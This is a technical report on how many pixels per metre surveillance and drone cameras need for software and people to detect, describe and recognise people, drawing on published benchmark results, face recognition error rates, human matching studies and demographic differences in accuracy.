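Later scores on TinyPerson are no higher. *Local Information Matters* (2025) reports 58.8% for a network built mainly to count crowds. The compact detector in *FSDETR* (2026) reached 49.0%, and 31.9% for people of 2 to 8 pixels. In *Aerial image detection algorithm based on multiscale feature aggregation*, Li, Ding and colleagues' own model reached 29.8%, and the four small YOLO models they compared it with scored between 24% and 26%. These networks are much smaller than Islam's, which has 376 million parameters. FSDETR has about 15 million and the crowd-counting network about 30 million. The lack of improvement may therefore be due more to the size of the networks than to a limit in the pixels.

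AP depends heavily on how closely a detected box must match the true one. SSPNet scored 79.5% when a quarter overlap was enough and 8.6% when three quarters was required, because a one-pixel error removes much of a tiny box's overlap. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a detector for very low-power hardware that works on images 256 pixels wide, in which the people in VisDrone have a median height of 4.1 pixels. Its AP was 44% at a quarter overlap and 11% at a half. Yu and colleagues consider the looser rule suitable for sea rescue, where finding someone matters more than drawing an exact box.

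A detector that must raise few false alarms is likely to find far fewer people than its AP suggests. SSPNet had the highest AP of the detectors that Hong and colleagues compared, but its miss rate for people of 2 to 20 pixels was 83%. TinyPerson's annotators marked 6,318 objects, about 9%, as uncertain because they were hard to recognise as human, and the scoring leaves these out. The benchmark therefore measures how well software finds people whom a careful human viewer can recognise.

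VisDrone is larger and closer to city surveillance. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) lists 6,471 training images, 548 validation images and 1,610 test images, from 14 cities. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues' survey, *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), says drones took them from heights of 30 to 100 m. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) reports that 69% of objects in the validation images are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 31% are smaller than 16 by 16. Nguyen and colleagues report that Cascade R-CNN was about half as accurate on VisDrone as on ordinary photographs, and that Faster R-CNN lost about 30% on TinyPerson. Those losses are for detectors from around 2019.

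VisDrone's usual AP is stricter than TinyPerson's because it averages the score over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. On the validation images, the best version of Wang and colleagues' detector scored 40.6%, and the best combination Becker and colleagues tried scored 42.9%. Islam reached 48.4% with input images of 2048 by 1152 pixels, 6.1 points above the strongest earlier result Islam lists.

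All of these are averages over ten classes, most of them vehicles, and people are harder to find than cars. In *Attention from Above* (2026), one model's AP at half overlap was 74% for cars, 39% for "pedestrian" (people standing or walking) and 31% for "people" (those in other poses). At the model's chosen threshold, 46% of its pedestrian boxes were right, and it found 39% of the pedestrians. Islam's detector is much stronger overall, but its average does not show how much of the improvement applies to people.

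### Detection scores for faces

The main test for face detection is WIDER FACE, a set of 32,203 photographs with 393,703 marked faces. Its easy, medium and hard sets are based on how well an older program, EdgeBox, could locate the faces. EdgeBox found 92%, 76% and 34% of them respectively, according to *Drone LAMS* (Luo, Chen and Ma, 2020). The hard set is mostly small faces, but it also includes hidden and turned ones, so the three sets don't correspond directly to face size in pixels. Luo and colleagues used a 1.8-megabyte version of the detector RetinaFace, which reached an average precision of 81% on the hard set, and larger versions should do better.

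Luo and colleagues also tested how distance affects RetinaFace, using photographs from an older set, DroneFace, rather than their own drone images. The makers of DroneFace had simulated a drone by mounting a GoPro camera on a pole and photographing 11 people at distances of 2 to 17 m. With the camera at 1.5 m, level with the face, RetinaFace's AP was 100% up to a horizontal distance of 8.5 m and dropped sharply beyond that. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the face becoming smaller than the smallest area the detector could process.

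*BirdsEye-RU* (Khan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the camera data needed to convert the distance into pixels. The DroneFace photographs are 3680 pixels wide, with a viewing angle of 170°. The formula for an ordinary lens fails at such a wide angle, but if the lens spreads its pixels evenly, there are 3680 / 170 = 21.6 pixels per degree. A face 16 cm wide covers 1.08° at 8.5 m, so it is about 23 pixels wide, or 146 px/m. If the 170° refers to the image's diagonal, as camera makers often state it, the face is about 29 pixels wide.

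The detector may have received fewer pixels, because Luo and colleagues discuss reducing images to Full HD to save computation. If they did so here, the face was only 12 to 15 pixels wide when RetinaFace processed it. This small detector therefore seems to have needed between 12 and 29 pixels across a frontal face to find every face. The people stood still in good photographs, so a moving subject in compressed video would need more.

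A higher camera angle also lowered the scores, because the forehead and hair hide more of the face. Luo and colleagues built Drone LAMS, a dataset of 4,001 images and 43,531 faces from 261 drone videos, to train detectors for such views. They marked only faces more than 15 pixels wide and high, so the dataset has no labels for testing detectors on smaller faces.

The faces in BirdsEye-RU are smaller, most commonly about 10 pixels in size. Khan and colleagues collected 2,978 overhead images with 8,448 faces but published no detector scores, so the dataset doesn't show whether software can detect faces this small. They also reduced every image to 640 by 640 pixels, the usual input size of YOLO detectors. The same reduction would make a DroneFace photograph almost six times narrower, and the 23-pixel face at 8.5 m would become 4 pixels wide. Software that shrinks its input this way discards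 most of the pixels that an expensive camera provides, which a buyer who compares cameras by resolution may not realise.

### Describing a person

A pedestrian attribute classifier scales the image inside the detector's box to a fixed size and returns a score for each attribute, such as sex, age group, clothing or a carried object. Most attributes are yes-or-no questions, and for many of them one answer is rare, which makes accuracy misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people carry a backpack, and a classifier finds 60 of them but wrongly reports a backpack on 90 of the other 900. It classifies 870 people correctly, or 87%, but a program that always answers "no backpack" would be correct for 90%.

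Researchers therefore use mean accuracy, which averages the success rate among people who have the attribute with the rate among people who do not. The classifier in the example scores (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%, and the program that always reports no backpack scores 50%. A second measure, the F1 score, compares the list of attributes reported for each person with the true list and penalises both omissions and false entries. Neither measure shows how often a single report is right, which in the example is 60 out of 150 reported backpacks.

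Published scores also give little guidance on pixel requirements, because the main benchmarks, PETA, RAP and PA-100K, mix pedestrians of very different heights in pixels, and researchers usually report one score for the whole set. But the physical size of each feature limits what can remain visible. The table uses rough sizes for a person 1.7 m tall, seen from the side or the front.

| Feature and its width | 10 px/m (17 px tall) | 25 px/m (43 px tall) | 62.5 px/m (106 px tall) | 125 px/m (213 px tall) | 250 px/m (425 px tall) |
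|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, 45 cm | 4.5 | 11 | 28 | 56 | 113 |
| Backpack, 30 cm | 3 | 7.5 | 19 | 38 | 75 |
| Face, 16 cm | 1.6 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Phone in the hand, 7 cm | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 18 |
| Lens of a pair of glasses, 5 cm | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 13 |

As pixel density falls, coat colour stays recognisable longest, because it covers many pixels and doesn't depend on shape. But most video formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so at 10 px/m a coat has about two colour samples across its width. Large carried objects stay recognisable next longest, if they contrast with the clothing. A dark backpack on a dark coat can disappear at a density at which a red one is clear.

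A classifier has to infer sex and age group from several features of different sizes. It infers sex from hair, build and clothing, which vary with fashion, season and country. It can separate a small child from an adult by height if the software has the camera's position, but at 10 px/m each pixel covers 10 cm. Telling a 30-year-old from a 60-year-old depends mostly on the face, hair and posture, so it needs a much higher pixel density.

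By these sizes, the 2014 IEC figure of 62.5 px/m for distinctive clothing suits a coat, which would be 28 pixels wide. The 2025 edition's stricter 125 px/m is cautious for a backpack but sensible for glasses or age. Steep camera angles also limit what can be described, since a drone directly overhead shows hair, shoulders and perhaps a bag, but not the face or most of the clothing.

Human viewers also lose fine features at low resolution. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise*, photographed streets, harbours and villages from 30, 60 and 100 m at 3840 by 2160 pixels, then reduced the images to a half and a quarter of that size. Pedestrians and bicycles lost far more detail than vehicles. They often turned into blur or noise, and annotators could no longer mark their outlines and orientation precisely.

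### Why detection needs fewer pixels than recognition

A detector has to tell people from everything else, which usually looks very different. Almost any upright shape with a head and legs on a pavement is a person. Recognition software has to tell people apart by differences of a few millimetres in their faces. At 13 px/m, the upper end of the second band in TinyPerson, a person is 22 pixels tall and a detector has a fair chance of finding them, but their pupils are 0.8 pixels apart, so a single pixel can cover both.

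Detecting a person also tolerates more error than recognising a face. A box that is one pixel out of place still leads an operator to the right spot on a beach. In a face 4 pixels wide, misplacing an eye by one pixel is an error of a quarter of the face's width, so the system can't align the face for comparison.

Description falls between the two, and its errors are harder to notice. A detector that finds nothing draws no box, but an attribute classifier usually returns an answer for every box it receives, however small. When the pixels hold no evidence, the answer reflects what was common in the training images, or the surroundings. Suppose a classifier reports "man, dark coat, no glasses" for someone 43 pixels tall, filmed at 25 px/m. The coat is 11 pixels wide and its colour is probably right. Each lens would cover little more than one pixel, so "no glasses" mainly reflects how few people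 in the training images wore them.

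## How does recognition fall off as a face loses pixels?

Recognition networks keep most of their accuracy until a face is quite small, then lose it quickly. In tests on shrunken photographs, errors begin to rise when the distance between the pupils (IPD) falls to between 30 and 20 pixels, and recognition breaks down between about 10 and 5 pixels. Untrained people comparing strangers' faces do much worse than the networks at most of these sizes. Nearly all of these tests use software to shrink good photographs, and a face that a camera captures at the same size is harder to recognise.

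### What each step loses

A recognition system detects the face, aligns it, computes an embedding, compares it with a stored one and applies a threshold. Detection is the least demanding step. Li and colleagues report that leading detectors do very well on faces larger than about 20 by 20 pixels, or an interpupillary distance (IPD) of about 8 pixels.

Alignment then scales the face to fit the network's input. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022) lists eye positions 36 pixels apart for the usual crop of 112 by 112 pixels. A face has that IPD in the camera image at about 570 px/m, and the software has to enlarge any smaller face. At an IPD of 5 pixels, the whole crop comes from about 16 by 16 camera pixels, and interpolation supplies the other 98% of the values.

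The crop size also limits the benefit of extra pixels. OSAC's lower bound of 64 pixels between the eyes is nearly twice the distance in the standard crop. The extra pixels still help, because shrinking a larger face averages out noise and hides some blur. Some networks can use more pixels, such as the older FaceNet, which takes a crop of 160 by 160 pixels with the eyes 81 pixels apart.

The software must find the eyes before it can place them correctly in the crop. Kumar and Chellappa, in *S2 LD*, found that landmark detectors trained on sharp faces do poorly on small ones, and that this lowers verification accuracy. On a small face, an error of one pixel can distort the scale of the crop. By a rough calculation, if the eyes are 5 pixels apart and the software measures 4, it enlarges the face 25% too much and puts the eyes 45 pixels apart in the crop instead of 36.

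In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) tested a crop of almost exactly that tightness on sharp faces. They measured the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The tighter crop raised the EER from 0.04% to 0.25% for ArcFace, a widely used open-source network, and from 0.39% to 4.73% for EdgeFace-XS, a compact network for small devices. Real alignment usually fits several landmarks at once, which averages out part of the error in their positions.

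The network then turns the crop into an embedding, typically 512 numbers long. The software compares two embeddings a and b by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score lies between −1 and 1, and unrelated faces usually score low. When the probe image loses detail, its embedding moves away from that of the same person's gallery photograph, and the score falls. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) measured this with three networks in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*. As they shrank the probes, same-person scores fell while different-person scores barely changed.

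At a fixed threshold, lost pixels mainly cause misses. If a sharp probe scores 0.70 against the right photograph and a small one scores 0.45, a threshold of 0.50 accepts the first and rejects the second. A stranger who scores 0.20 with the sharp probe still scores about 0.20 with the small one, so both are rejected. A system with no threshold always returns its best candidate, so lost pixels can make it return the wrong name when the right person's score falls below a lookalike's.

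### Where accuracy drops in controlled tests

Researchers disagree about the smallest usable face partly because they mean different things by it. In their survey, Li and colleagues found that many papers report problems below 32 by 32 pixels (an IPD of about 13 pixels), while others put the minimum for identification at 16 by 16 (an IPD of about 6). The survey also cites Wang and colleagues, who distinguish the best resolution, at which accuracy and speed are ideally balanced, from the minimal resolution, below which accuracy falls rapidly. They concluded that the minimal resolution depends on the method and the images.

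Hurtik and Sochor, of the biometrics company Innovatrics, tested the upper end of the curve. They cropped faces from varied, uncontrolled photographs at five sizes and measured the EER of four networks. The table converts the crop sizes to IPD using the standard eye positions.

| Crop width (px) | IPD (px) | Density (px/m) | ArcFace | TopoFR | LVFace-L | EdgeFace-XS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
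| 224 | 72 | 1100 | 0.20% | 0.16% | 0.28% | 1.34% |
| 168 | 54 | 860 | 0.20% | 0.16% | 0.29% | 1.36% |
| 112 | 36 | 570 | 0.21% | 0.17% | 0.30% | 1.40% |
| 96 | 31 | 490 | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.32% | 1.45% |
| 64 | 21 | 330 | 0.39% | 0.30% | 0.45% | 1.86% |

Doubling the crop from 112 to 224 pixels made almost no difference to recognition. This is probably due to the networks as much as the faces, since Hurtik and Sochor shrank crops to 112 pixels before computing embeddings in at least one of their other experiments. Between 96 and 64 pixels, ArcFace's equal error rate rose by 70%, but from a very low base. The choice of network mattered more than the number of pixels, as EdgeFace-XS made more errors at 224 pixels than the other three networks did at 64.

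A face's embedding can change a great deal before the error rate does. Hurtik and Sochor compared each face's embedding at 64 pixels with its embedding at 112. The cosine similarity was 0.94 for ArcFace but 0.71 for LVFace-L. Even so, LVFace-L's EER rose only from 0.30% to 0.45%. A network like LVFace-L might do worse when the gallery photograph is sharp and only the probe is small, as is usual in surveillance.

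Bhatta and colleagues took photographs from MORPH, a collection of American mugshots, and shrank the probes from 224 by 224 pixels to 84, 56, 42 and 28 pixels wide while leaving the gallery sharp. If the eyes are in the standard positions, the smallest probes had about 9 pixels between the pupils. At that size, ArcFace put the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women, even though everyone searched for had a photograph in the gallery. MagFace and AdaFace, two networks whose training takes image quality into account, showed the same pattern.

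The result was worse for women than for men, and the difference between the sexes was much larger than the one between African-American and Caucasian people. Women's scores were closer to the danger zone before any shrinking. Bhatta and colleagues measured the gap between same-person and different-person scores with the statistic

d′ = |μ_G − μ_I| / √((σ_G² + σ_I²) / 2)

where μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the same-person scores, and μ_I and σ_I are those of the different-person scores. In searches with sharp probes, ArcFace's d′ was 10.0 for African-American men and 8.5 for Caucasian men, but 7.3 for Caucasian women and 6.9 for African-American women. Shrinking the probe lowers μ_G, and the groups with the smaller gap run out of room first.

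Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*, tested even smaller faces. They shrank mugshots of Black men to 18 by 18 and 14 by 14 pixels, which gives IPDs of about 6 and 5 pixels, and used AdaFace to search galleries of 2,500 to about 12,900 people. They first fixed the threshold at 0.495, the value that balanced the two kinds of error for sharp probes in one gallery, then tuned it separately for each probe size and gallery. The ranges in the table cover nine galleries.

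| Probe | Enrolled people accepted, fixed threshold | Enrolled people accepted, tuned threshold | Strangers accepted, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 98.9–99.8% | 99.6–99.9% | 0.1–0.5% |
| IPD about 6 px | 23–44% | 87–94% | 7–14% |
| IPD about 5 px | 0.6–1.7% | 63–72% | 28–38% |

At an interpupillary distance (IPD) of 6 pixels, the fixed threshold of 0.495 rejected most enrolled people, although their faces still held useful information. Lowering it to the best range for these probes, 0.35 to 0.39, recovered most of the misses but also made the system accept about one stranger in ten. At 5 pixels no threshold worked well, and even with the best one, the system misidentified between 16% and 34% of the enrolled people it accepted. One pixel of IPD made more difference than any change in the gallery. Moderately blurring the mugshots without shrinking them harmed recognition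 about as much as shrinking them to 18 pixels.

No operator can use the tuned threshold, because setting it requires knowing in advance who is in the gallery. The fixed threshold is therefore the realistic case. An operator could estimate the size of each probe and lower the threshold for small ones, but the system would then wrongly match more strangers to people in the gallery.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, reduced computer-generated faces to between 64% and 1% of their original size, enlarged them again and searched for them with ArcFace in galleries of 167. False negatives rose as the resolution fell, and false positives were most common near the original quality. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest false negative rate. These results agree with the effect of a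 fixed threshold in the mugshot tests.

Each probe was a degraded copy of the picture in the gallery, so age, expression and lighting matched perfectly, which made recognition easier and lowered the miss rates. But Cuellar and colleagues also raised the miss rates by forcing the software to compare images in which it had found no face, which a working system would normally reject. The curves are therefore better evidence that recognition worsens as faces lose pixels than of the face size at which a real system would fail.

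### People and an algorithm on the same faces

A person usually checks the candidates that recognition software returns, so the limits of human viewers also matter. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, tested 100 untrained students and university employees on 320 pairs of mugshots of men. Each pair had one sharp photograph and one shrunk to an IPD of 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels, then enlarged to the same size on screen. The task imitates the step at which a Detroit examiner picked out a man named Williams, who was then wrongly arrested.

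Half the pairs showed the same man and half showed two different men. Viewers had 15 seconds to answer "No", "Probably Not", "Unsure", "Probably Yes" or "Yes". To calculate accuracy, the researchers counted "Probably Yes" as "Yes" and "Probably Not" as "No". To measure certainty, they gave one point for "Yes" or "No", half a point for either "Probably" answer and nothing for "Unsure". ArcFace compared the same pairs at a threshold of 0.356, which corresponds to a false match rate of one in 10,000.

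| IPD (px) | Density (px/m) | Viewers, all pairs | Viewers, same man | Viewers, different men | Viewers' certainty | ArcFace, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 480 | 66.2% | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 320 | 63.5% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 240 | 58.3% | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 160 | 50.7% | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 80 | 35.9% | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

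As faces shrank from 30 to 10 pixels, human viewers' accuracy fell from moderate to chance, but their confidence barely changed. ArcFace made at most three errors in 64 pairs at each of these sizes. For the 15-pixel face in the entrance hall, the viewers were right 58% of the time and ArcFace 100%.

No man appeared in more than one pair, so each IPD was tested on a different 64 pairs, and part of the difference between neighbouring rows may come from some pairs being harder than others. Each pair counts for 1.6 percentage points of ArcFace's score. ArcFace got 61 pairs right at 10 pixels, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 98%, so its rise from 96.9% to 100% as the faces shrank could be due to chance.

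The researchers also used ArcFace itself to select difficult pairs, choosing photographs of the same man with low scores and of different men with high ones. They then tested ArcFace on shrunken versions of the same photographs. Its results down to 10 pixels therefore show that shrinking seldom pushed a score across the threshold, not how accurate ArcFace would be on new faces. The selection also makes the pairs harder than random ones for people, but nobody knows by how much.

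"Unsure" answers seem to count as errors, which probably explains part of why accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing. At 5 pixels, the certainty score implies that at most 29% of answers were "Unsure". If the share was that high, viewers were right in 51% of the pairs they judged, about what guessing would give. If it was lower, they were right slightly less than half the time, as might happen with pairs chosen to mislead.

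The ArcFace result at 5 pixels is an anomaly. ArcFace accepted only 6 of the 32 pairs showing the same man, but 21 of the 32 showing different men. Lost detail should push both kinds of pair below the threshold, as it did in the later mugshot test, where the fixed threshold rejected every stranger at the same IPD. The two tests used different networks and thresholds, but that does not explain why different men would match more often than the same man. Merino and colleagues conclude from this row that people outperform the algorithm on very small faces. The result needs to be repeated before it can support that conclusion or a figure for ArcFace at 5 pixels.

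Even the top row gives little evidence of how pixel count affects people's accuracy, because the study had no comparable pairs at full size. Merino and colleagues cite two other tests. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses sharp frontal photographs taken in one session with different cameras, 300 untrained viewers were right 89.9% of the time. In the Kent Face Matching Test, which pairs passport-style photographs with less controlled student ID photographs, 60 viewers were right 66% of the time, the same as viewers at 30 pixels in the mugshot test. Comparing strangers' faces is hard even with good images, so much of the error at 30 pixels may have nothing to do with resolution.

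### Trained examiners and familiar faces

Training helps much less with low-quality images than with high-quality ones. According to Merino and colleagues, Norell and colleagues showed 30 pairs of images to 17 forensic experts and 50 students. Each pair had a studio photograph and a surveillance image, which measured 286 by 386, 86 by 114 or 50 by 68 pixels. The experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the largest surveillance images to 45–54% on the smallest.

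The experts also became less certain as the quality fell, especially when the pair showed the same person. The certainty of the untrained viewers in the mugshot test hardly changed. An examiner who knows when an image is too poor to judge can decline to give a conclusion, which may help an investigation more than a few extra points of accuracy. The sizes in Norell's experiment refer to whole images, so they can't be converted into an IPD.

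Video quality also affects untrained viewers. In an experiment by Keval and Sasse, 80 people compared photographs with stills from CCTV video compressed to between 92 and 32 kilobits per second. Accuracy dropped by 6 to 18% as the bit rate fell. Participants reported that the eyes, nose and mouth became unclear, particularly on darker skin. They said they relied on features such as hair and face shape, which are the easiest for a person to change between two photographs.

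Viewers who know the person do better. In six experiments with celebrity faces, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose with both resolution and familiarity. Robertson and colleagues tested four police "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, on celebrity images of only 30 by 45 pixels. One scored 93% over 60 trials. A face that fills the width of such an image has an IPD of about 12 pixels, at which untrained viewers are close to guessing when the faces are strangers'. The officer had unusual talent and the faces were familiar, so the score does not show how much each contributed.

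Familiarity may also help because a viewer has seen the person from many angles and distances. Noyes and colleagues photographed people from 0.32 m and 2.70 m, which changes the apparent proportions of a face. According to Li and colleagues, this change made viewers worse at matching unfamiliar faces, but they matched familiar faces accurately in both conditions. An examiner with only one gallery photograph lacks this experience.

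Viewers who know the people in a video can use body and gait as well as the face to recognise them. In a 1990s study, Burton and colleagues hid the face, the body or the gait of people in footage from a commercial security camera. Accuracy fell most when the face was hidden, so the face remained the main cue even in poor video.

These results support the order of the 2014 IEC levels, which require half as many pixels to recognise someone the viewer has seen before as to identify a stranger. They do not confirm the 125 px/m figure for recognition, which gives an IPD of 8 pixels. They also mean that showing footage to people who may know the suspect can work when a comparison by a stranger, or by software with a strict threshold, fails.

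### Why shrunken faces flatter an algorithm

Shrinking a photograph removes most of its noise and blur, while a small face straight from a camera keeps both. Shrinking can also preserve nearly perfect alignment. Bhatta and colleagues aligned the faces before shrinking them, and they acknowledge that this gave the network more information than it would have in practice. An eye located to within one pixel in a 224-pixel crop is accurate to an eighth of a pixel after the crop is shrunk to 28 pixels, whereas a one-pixel error on a face captured at 28 pixels stays one pixel. They add that detectors may discard faces that are too small to find or align, so a real system can fail before it compares any faces.

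The source photographs usually lack the other difficulties of surveillance video. Mugshots show people from the front, in even light and with neutral expressions, while people under a ceiling camera look down, turn away and walk through shadow. Controlled tests deliberately leave these factors out because they would hide the effect of resolution. The IPD at which recognition collapses in such a test is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a requirement for a camera.

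Li and colleagues report that Peng and colleagues found that recognition performance differs between images captured at low resolution and images shrunk to low resolution. The difference also affects software development, because developers choose methods by their test results. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues trained versions of a compact network, EdgeFace-S, on faces shrunk to different sizes. They tested each version on pairs with one shrunken face and on TinyFace, a set of faces that were small when captured. For TinyFace, the table gives mean average precision, which measures how high the right person's images rank in the search results.

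| Training faces | Accuracy on shrunken faces | TinyFace, learned alignment | TinyFace, padded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 78.9% | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| Shrunk to 56 px | 80.3% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| Shrunk to 28 px | 80.7% | 49.3% | 48.5% |

Training at 28 pixels gave the best result on shrunken faces. On real small faces aligned by a neural network, it did worse than training on full-size faces. When the researchers used padded crops instead, it helped, but less than training at 56 pixels. The advantage on shrunken faces disappeared when the researchers swapped the interpolation methods for reducing and enlarging the 28-pixel training faces.

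A more elaborate method had the same problem. Luevano and colleagues trained a network on shrunken faces to imitate the embeddings that another network computes from the full-size originals. This raised accuracy on shrunken faces to 82.2%, the highest in that comparison, but on padded TinyFace crops the method did no better than plain training on shrunken faces. The networks had partly learned to undo one particular kind of shrinking. *An evaluation of super resolution for face recognition*, a study from the University of Twente, likewise found that software that reconstructs detail improved recognition of shrunken images but gave only a limited gain on real surveillance images.

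Some artificial tests are harder than real footage. Cuellar and colleagues enlarged their reduced faces by repeating pixels, which produces sharp-edged blocks that no lens creates. Bindemann and colleagues did something similar with photographs from the Glasgow test. According to Merino and colleagues, viewers' accuracy was about 60% when the face was 20, 14 or 8 pixels wide, compared with 89.9% on the original test. The blocks probably caused part of that loss, because Li and colleagues report that people recognise low-resolution faces better after a filter has blurred them. A single shrunken photograph is also harder to recognise than a person in a video, where an operator or a program may find a frame in which the person is closer or faces the camera.

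## How accurate is face recognition on real low-quality video?

Face recognition is accurate on video from well-placed fixed cameras and poor on single images of small faces from ordinary surveillance footage. In the 2024 round of NIST's video tests, the best algorithms missed at most 5% of enrolled people on five of six sets of video. On QMUL-SurvFace, a benchmark of surveillance stills in which the average face is 20 pixels wide, a recent method misses about 85% of enrolled people, even with a threshold so low that 30% of searches for strangers return a false match.

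QMUL-SurvFace is one of three public benchmarks in which the camera itself captured the faces at a small size.

| | TinyFace | QMUL-SurvFace | SCface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the faces | Social media photographs | Stills from 17 surveillance datasets | Surveillance cameras at three distances |
| People | 5,139 named, plus 153,428 faces of unnamed people | 15,573 | 130 |
| Face height (px) | 6–32, average 20 | 6–124, average 24 | About 20 at the far distance |
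| Density (px/m) | 100 on average | 125 on average | 100 at the far distance |
| IPD (px) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Gallery | Small faces | Small faces | Portraits |
| Main score | Rank-1 accuracy | Share of enrolled people found at a given FPIR | FNMR at each distance |

The densities are approximate because they use the width of the detected box as the width of the face. The SCface figure also depends on the assumption that faces have the same proportions as in TinyFace.

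### TinyFace

Cheng, Zhu and Gong built TinyFace for *Low-Resolution Face Recognition* (2018) because the faces in the usual test sets averaged at least 100 pixels high. They ran a face detector over social media photographs, discarded every face larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and spent about 280 hours removing false detections by hand.

Half of the named people are used for training. In the test, the software ranks about 158,000 gallery faces by similarity to each of 3,728 probe faces. The gallery faces are as small as the probes, and 4,443 of them show people who appear in the probes. Everyone in the probes is also in the gallery, and there is no threshold for accepting a match.

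In the first tests, CentreFace, the best of four existing networks, had a rank-1 accuracy of only 32.1%, compared with 65.2% on MegaFace, a test with large faces and a million distractors in the gallery. Cheng and colleagues reached 44.8% with a network trained on both shrunken faces and faces that were small in the original images.

They also repeated the test with the same numbers of people and images, using other social media photographs shrunk to 20 by 16 pixels, TinyFace's average size. CentreFace ranked the right person first in 39.2% of these searches and in the top 20 in 63.4%, compared with 32.1% and 44.5% on TinyFace. TinyFace's native faces were therefore harder to recognise at the same pixel count, as in the tests with shrunken faces described earlier.

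Accuracy has since more than doubled. Narayan and Patel (2026), in *FaceMoE*, report 76.2% for a network that divides the regions of the face among several specialised parts. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, reached 76.0% by adding a small trainable module to a network trained on sharper faces. The two results differ by seven probes, so they are effectively tied.

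| Network | Year | Rank-1 accuracy on TinyFace |
|---|---|---|
| CentreFace | 2018 | 32.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues' own network | 2018 | 44.8% |
| FaceLiVTv2, four compact versions | 2026 | 46.1–49.6% |
| EdgeFace-S, compact | 2026 | 61.4% |
| AdaFace, with no training on TinyFace | 2026 | 74.4% |
| Dilaver and Riggan's network | 2026 | 76.0% |
| FaceMoE | 2026 | 76.2% |

Most of the improvement came from larger networks and more training photographs, not from methods designed for small faces. In Narayan and Patel's comparison, an AdaFace network trained on 4 million web photographs scored 74.4% on TinyFace without any training on that dataset. Compact networks for phones and cameras do much worse. Those in *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) ranked the right person first in fewer than half of the searches.

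Alignment also affects the score. Luevano and colleagues obtained the 61.4% for EdgeFace-S after a neural network aligned the faces, and the same model scored 56.1% on padded crops. That gap is much larger than the one between the leading methods, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the researchers prepared the faces in the same way.

TinyFace shows that a large network can still pick the right person out of 158,000 images three times in four when the face is captured at about 100 px/m. However, the named people come from personal photo collections, so two pictures of one person may share a camera, a day and the lighting. This probably makes some matches easier than matching a street camera image to a police photograph.

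### QMUL-SurvFace

The faces in QMUL-SurvFace come from cameras in public places in several countries. Cheng, Zhu and Gong (2018), in *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge*, took them from 17 existing datasets made for recognising people by their whole bodies. The face detector found 463,507 faces. It found none in 47% of the body images, and the benchmark leaves those images out. An operational system would fail on them, so in this respect the benchmark is easier than real use.

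The main test imitates a watchlist. The gallery holds 3,000 people, with about 20 surveillance pictures each. The software searches the gallery with 182,323 single images of 10,254 people, most of whom are not in it. CentreFace was again the best of the networks tested in 2018. At an FPIR of 10% it found 13.8% of the enrolled people, and at 1% it found 3.1%. A search counted as successful if the right person scored above the threshold and was in the top 20.

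In 2026, Dilaver and Riggan's network identified 14.7% of enrolled people at an FPIR of 30%, 10.8% at 20% and about 6.9% at 10%. An FPIR of 30% is impractical, since three in every ten strangers would set off a false alert. CentreFace's figures for 2018 are about twice as high, but the two sets of scores are not evidence that recognition has got better or worse. The 2026 scores may not use the top-20 rule, and Dilaver and Riggan retrained only a small part of their network on surveillance faces, while CentreFace trained throughout on 220,890 of them.

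In Dilaver and Riggan's tests, rank-1 accuracy was about 20% on QMUL-SurvFace and 76% on TinyFace, even though the average face in QMUL-SurvFace is slightly larger. Pixel count therefore cannot explain the difference. The surveillance stills in QMUL-SurvFace have more motion blur, compression and noise, and the people in them rarely face the camera.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of image quality more directly by comparing QMUL-SurvFace with UCCS, a set of pictures of students that one camera took from far away with an 800 mm lens. Each test used 545 people, of whom 100 were in the gallery. At an FPIR of 10%, CentreFace found 90.4% of enrolled people in UCCS and 35.0% in QMUL-SurvFace. The UCCS faces had more pixels and were photographed with better optics, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

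It does show how much the number of people in the gallery matters. The same network found only 13.8% on the full QMUL-SurvFace test, which has 30 times as many.

QMUL-SurvFace averages 125 px/m, the 2014 IEC level for "recognition". A viewer who knows the person may recognise them at that density, but these results do not support using it for an automated watchlist that searches one still at a time.

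### SCface and the effect of distance

SCface shows the effect of distance because the same cameras filmed the same people at three distances. *Exploiting Multiple Representations* (2025), a study of 3D face models in surveillance, reports that the cameras were slightly above head height and the distances ranged from 1 to 4.2 m. The gallery photographs resemble mugshots.

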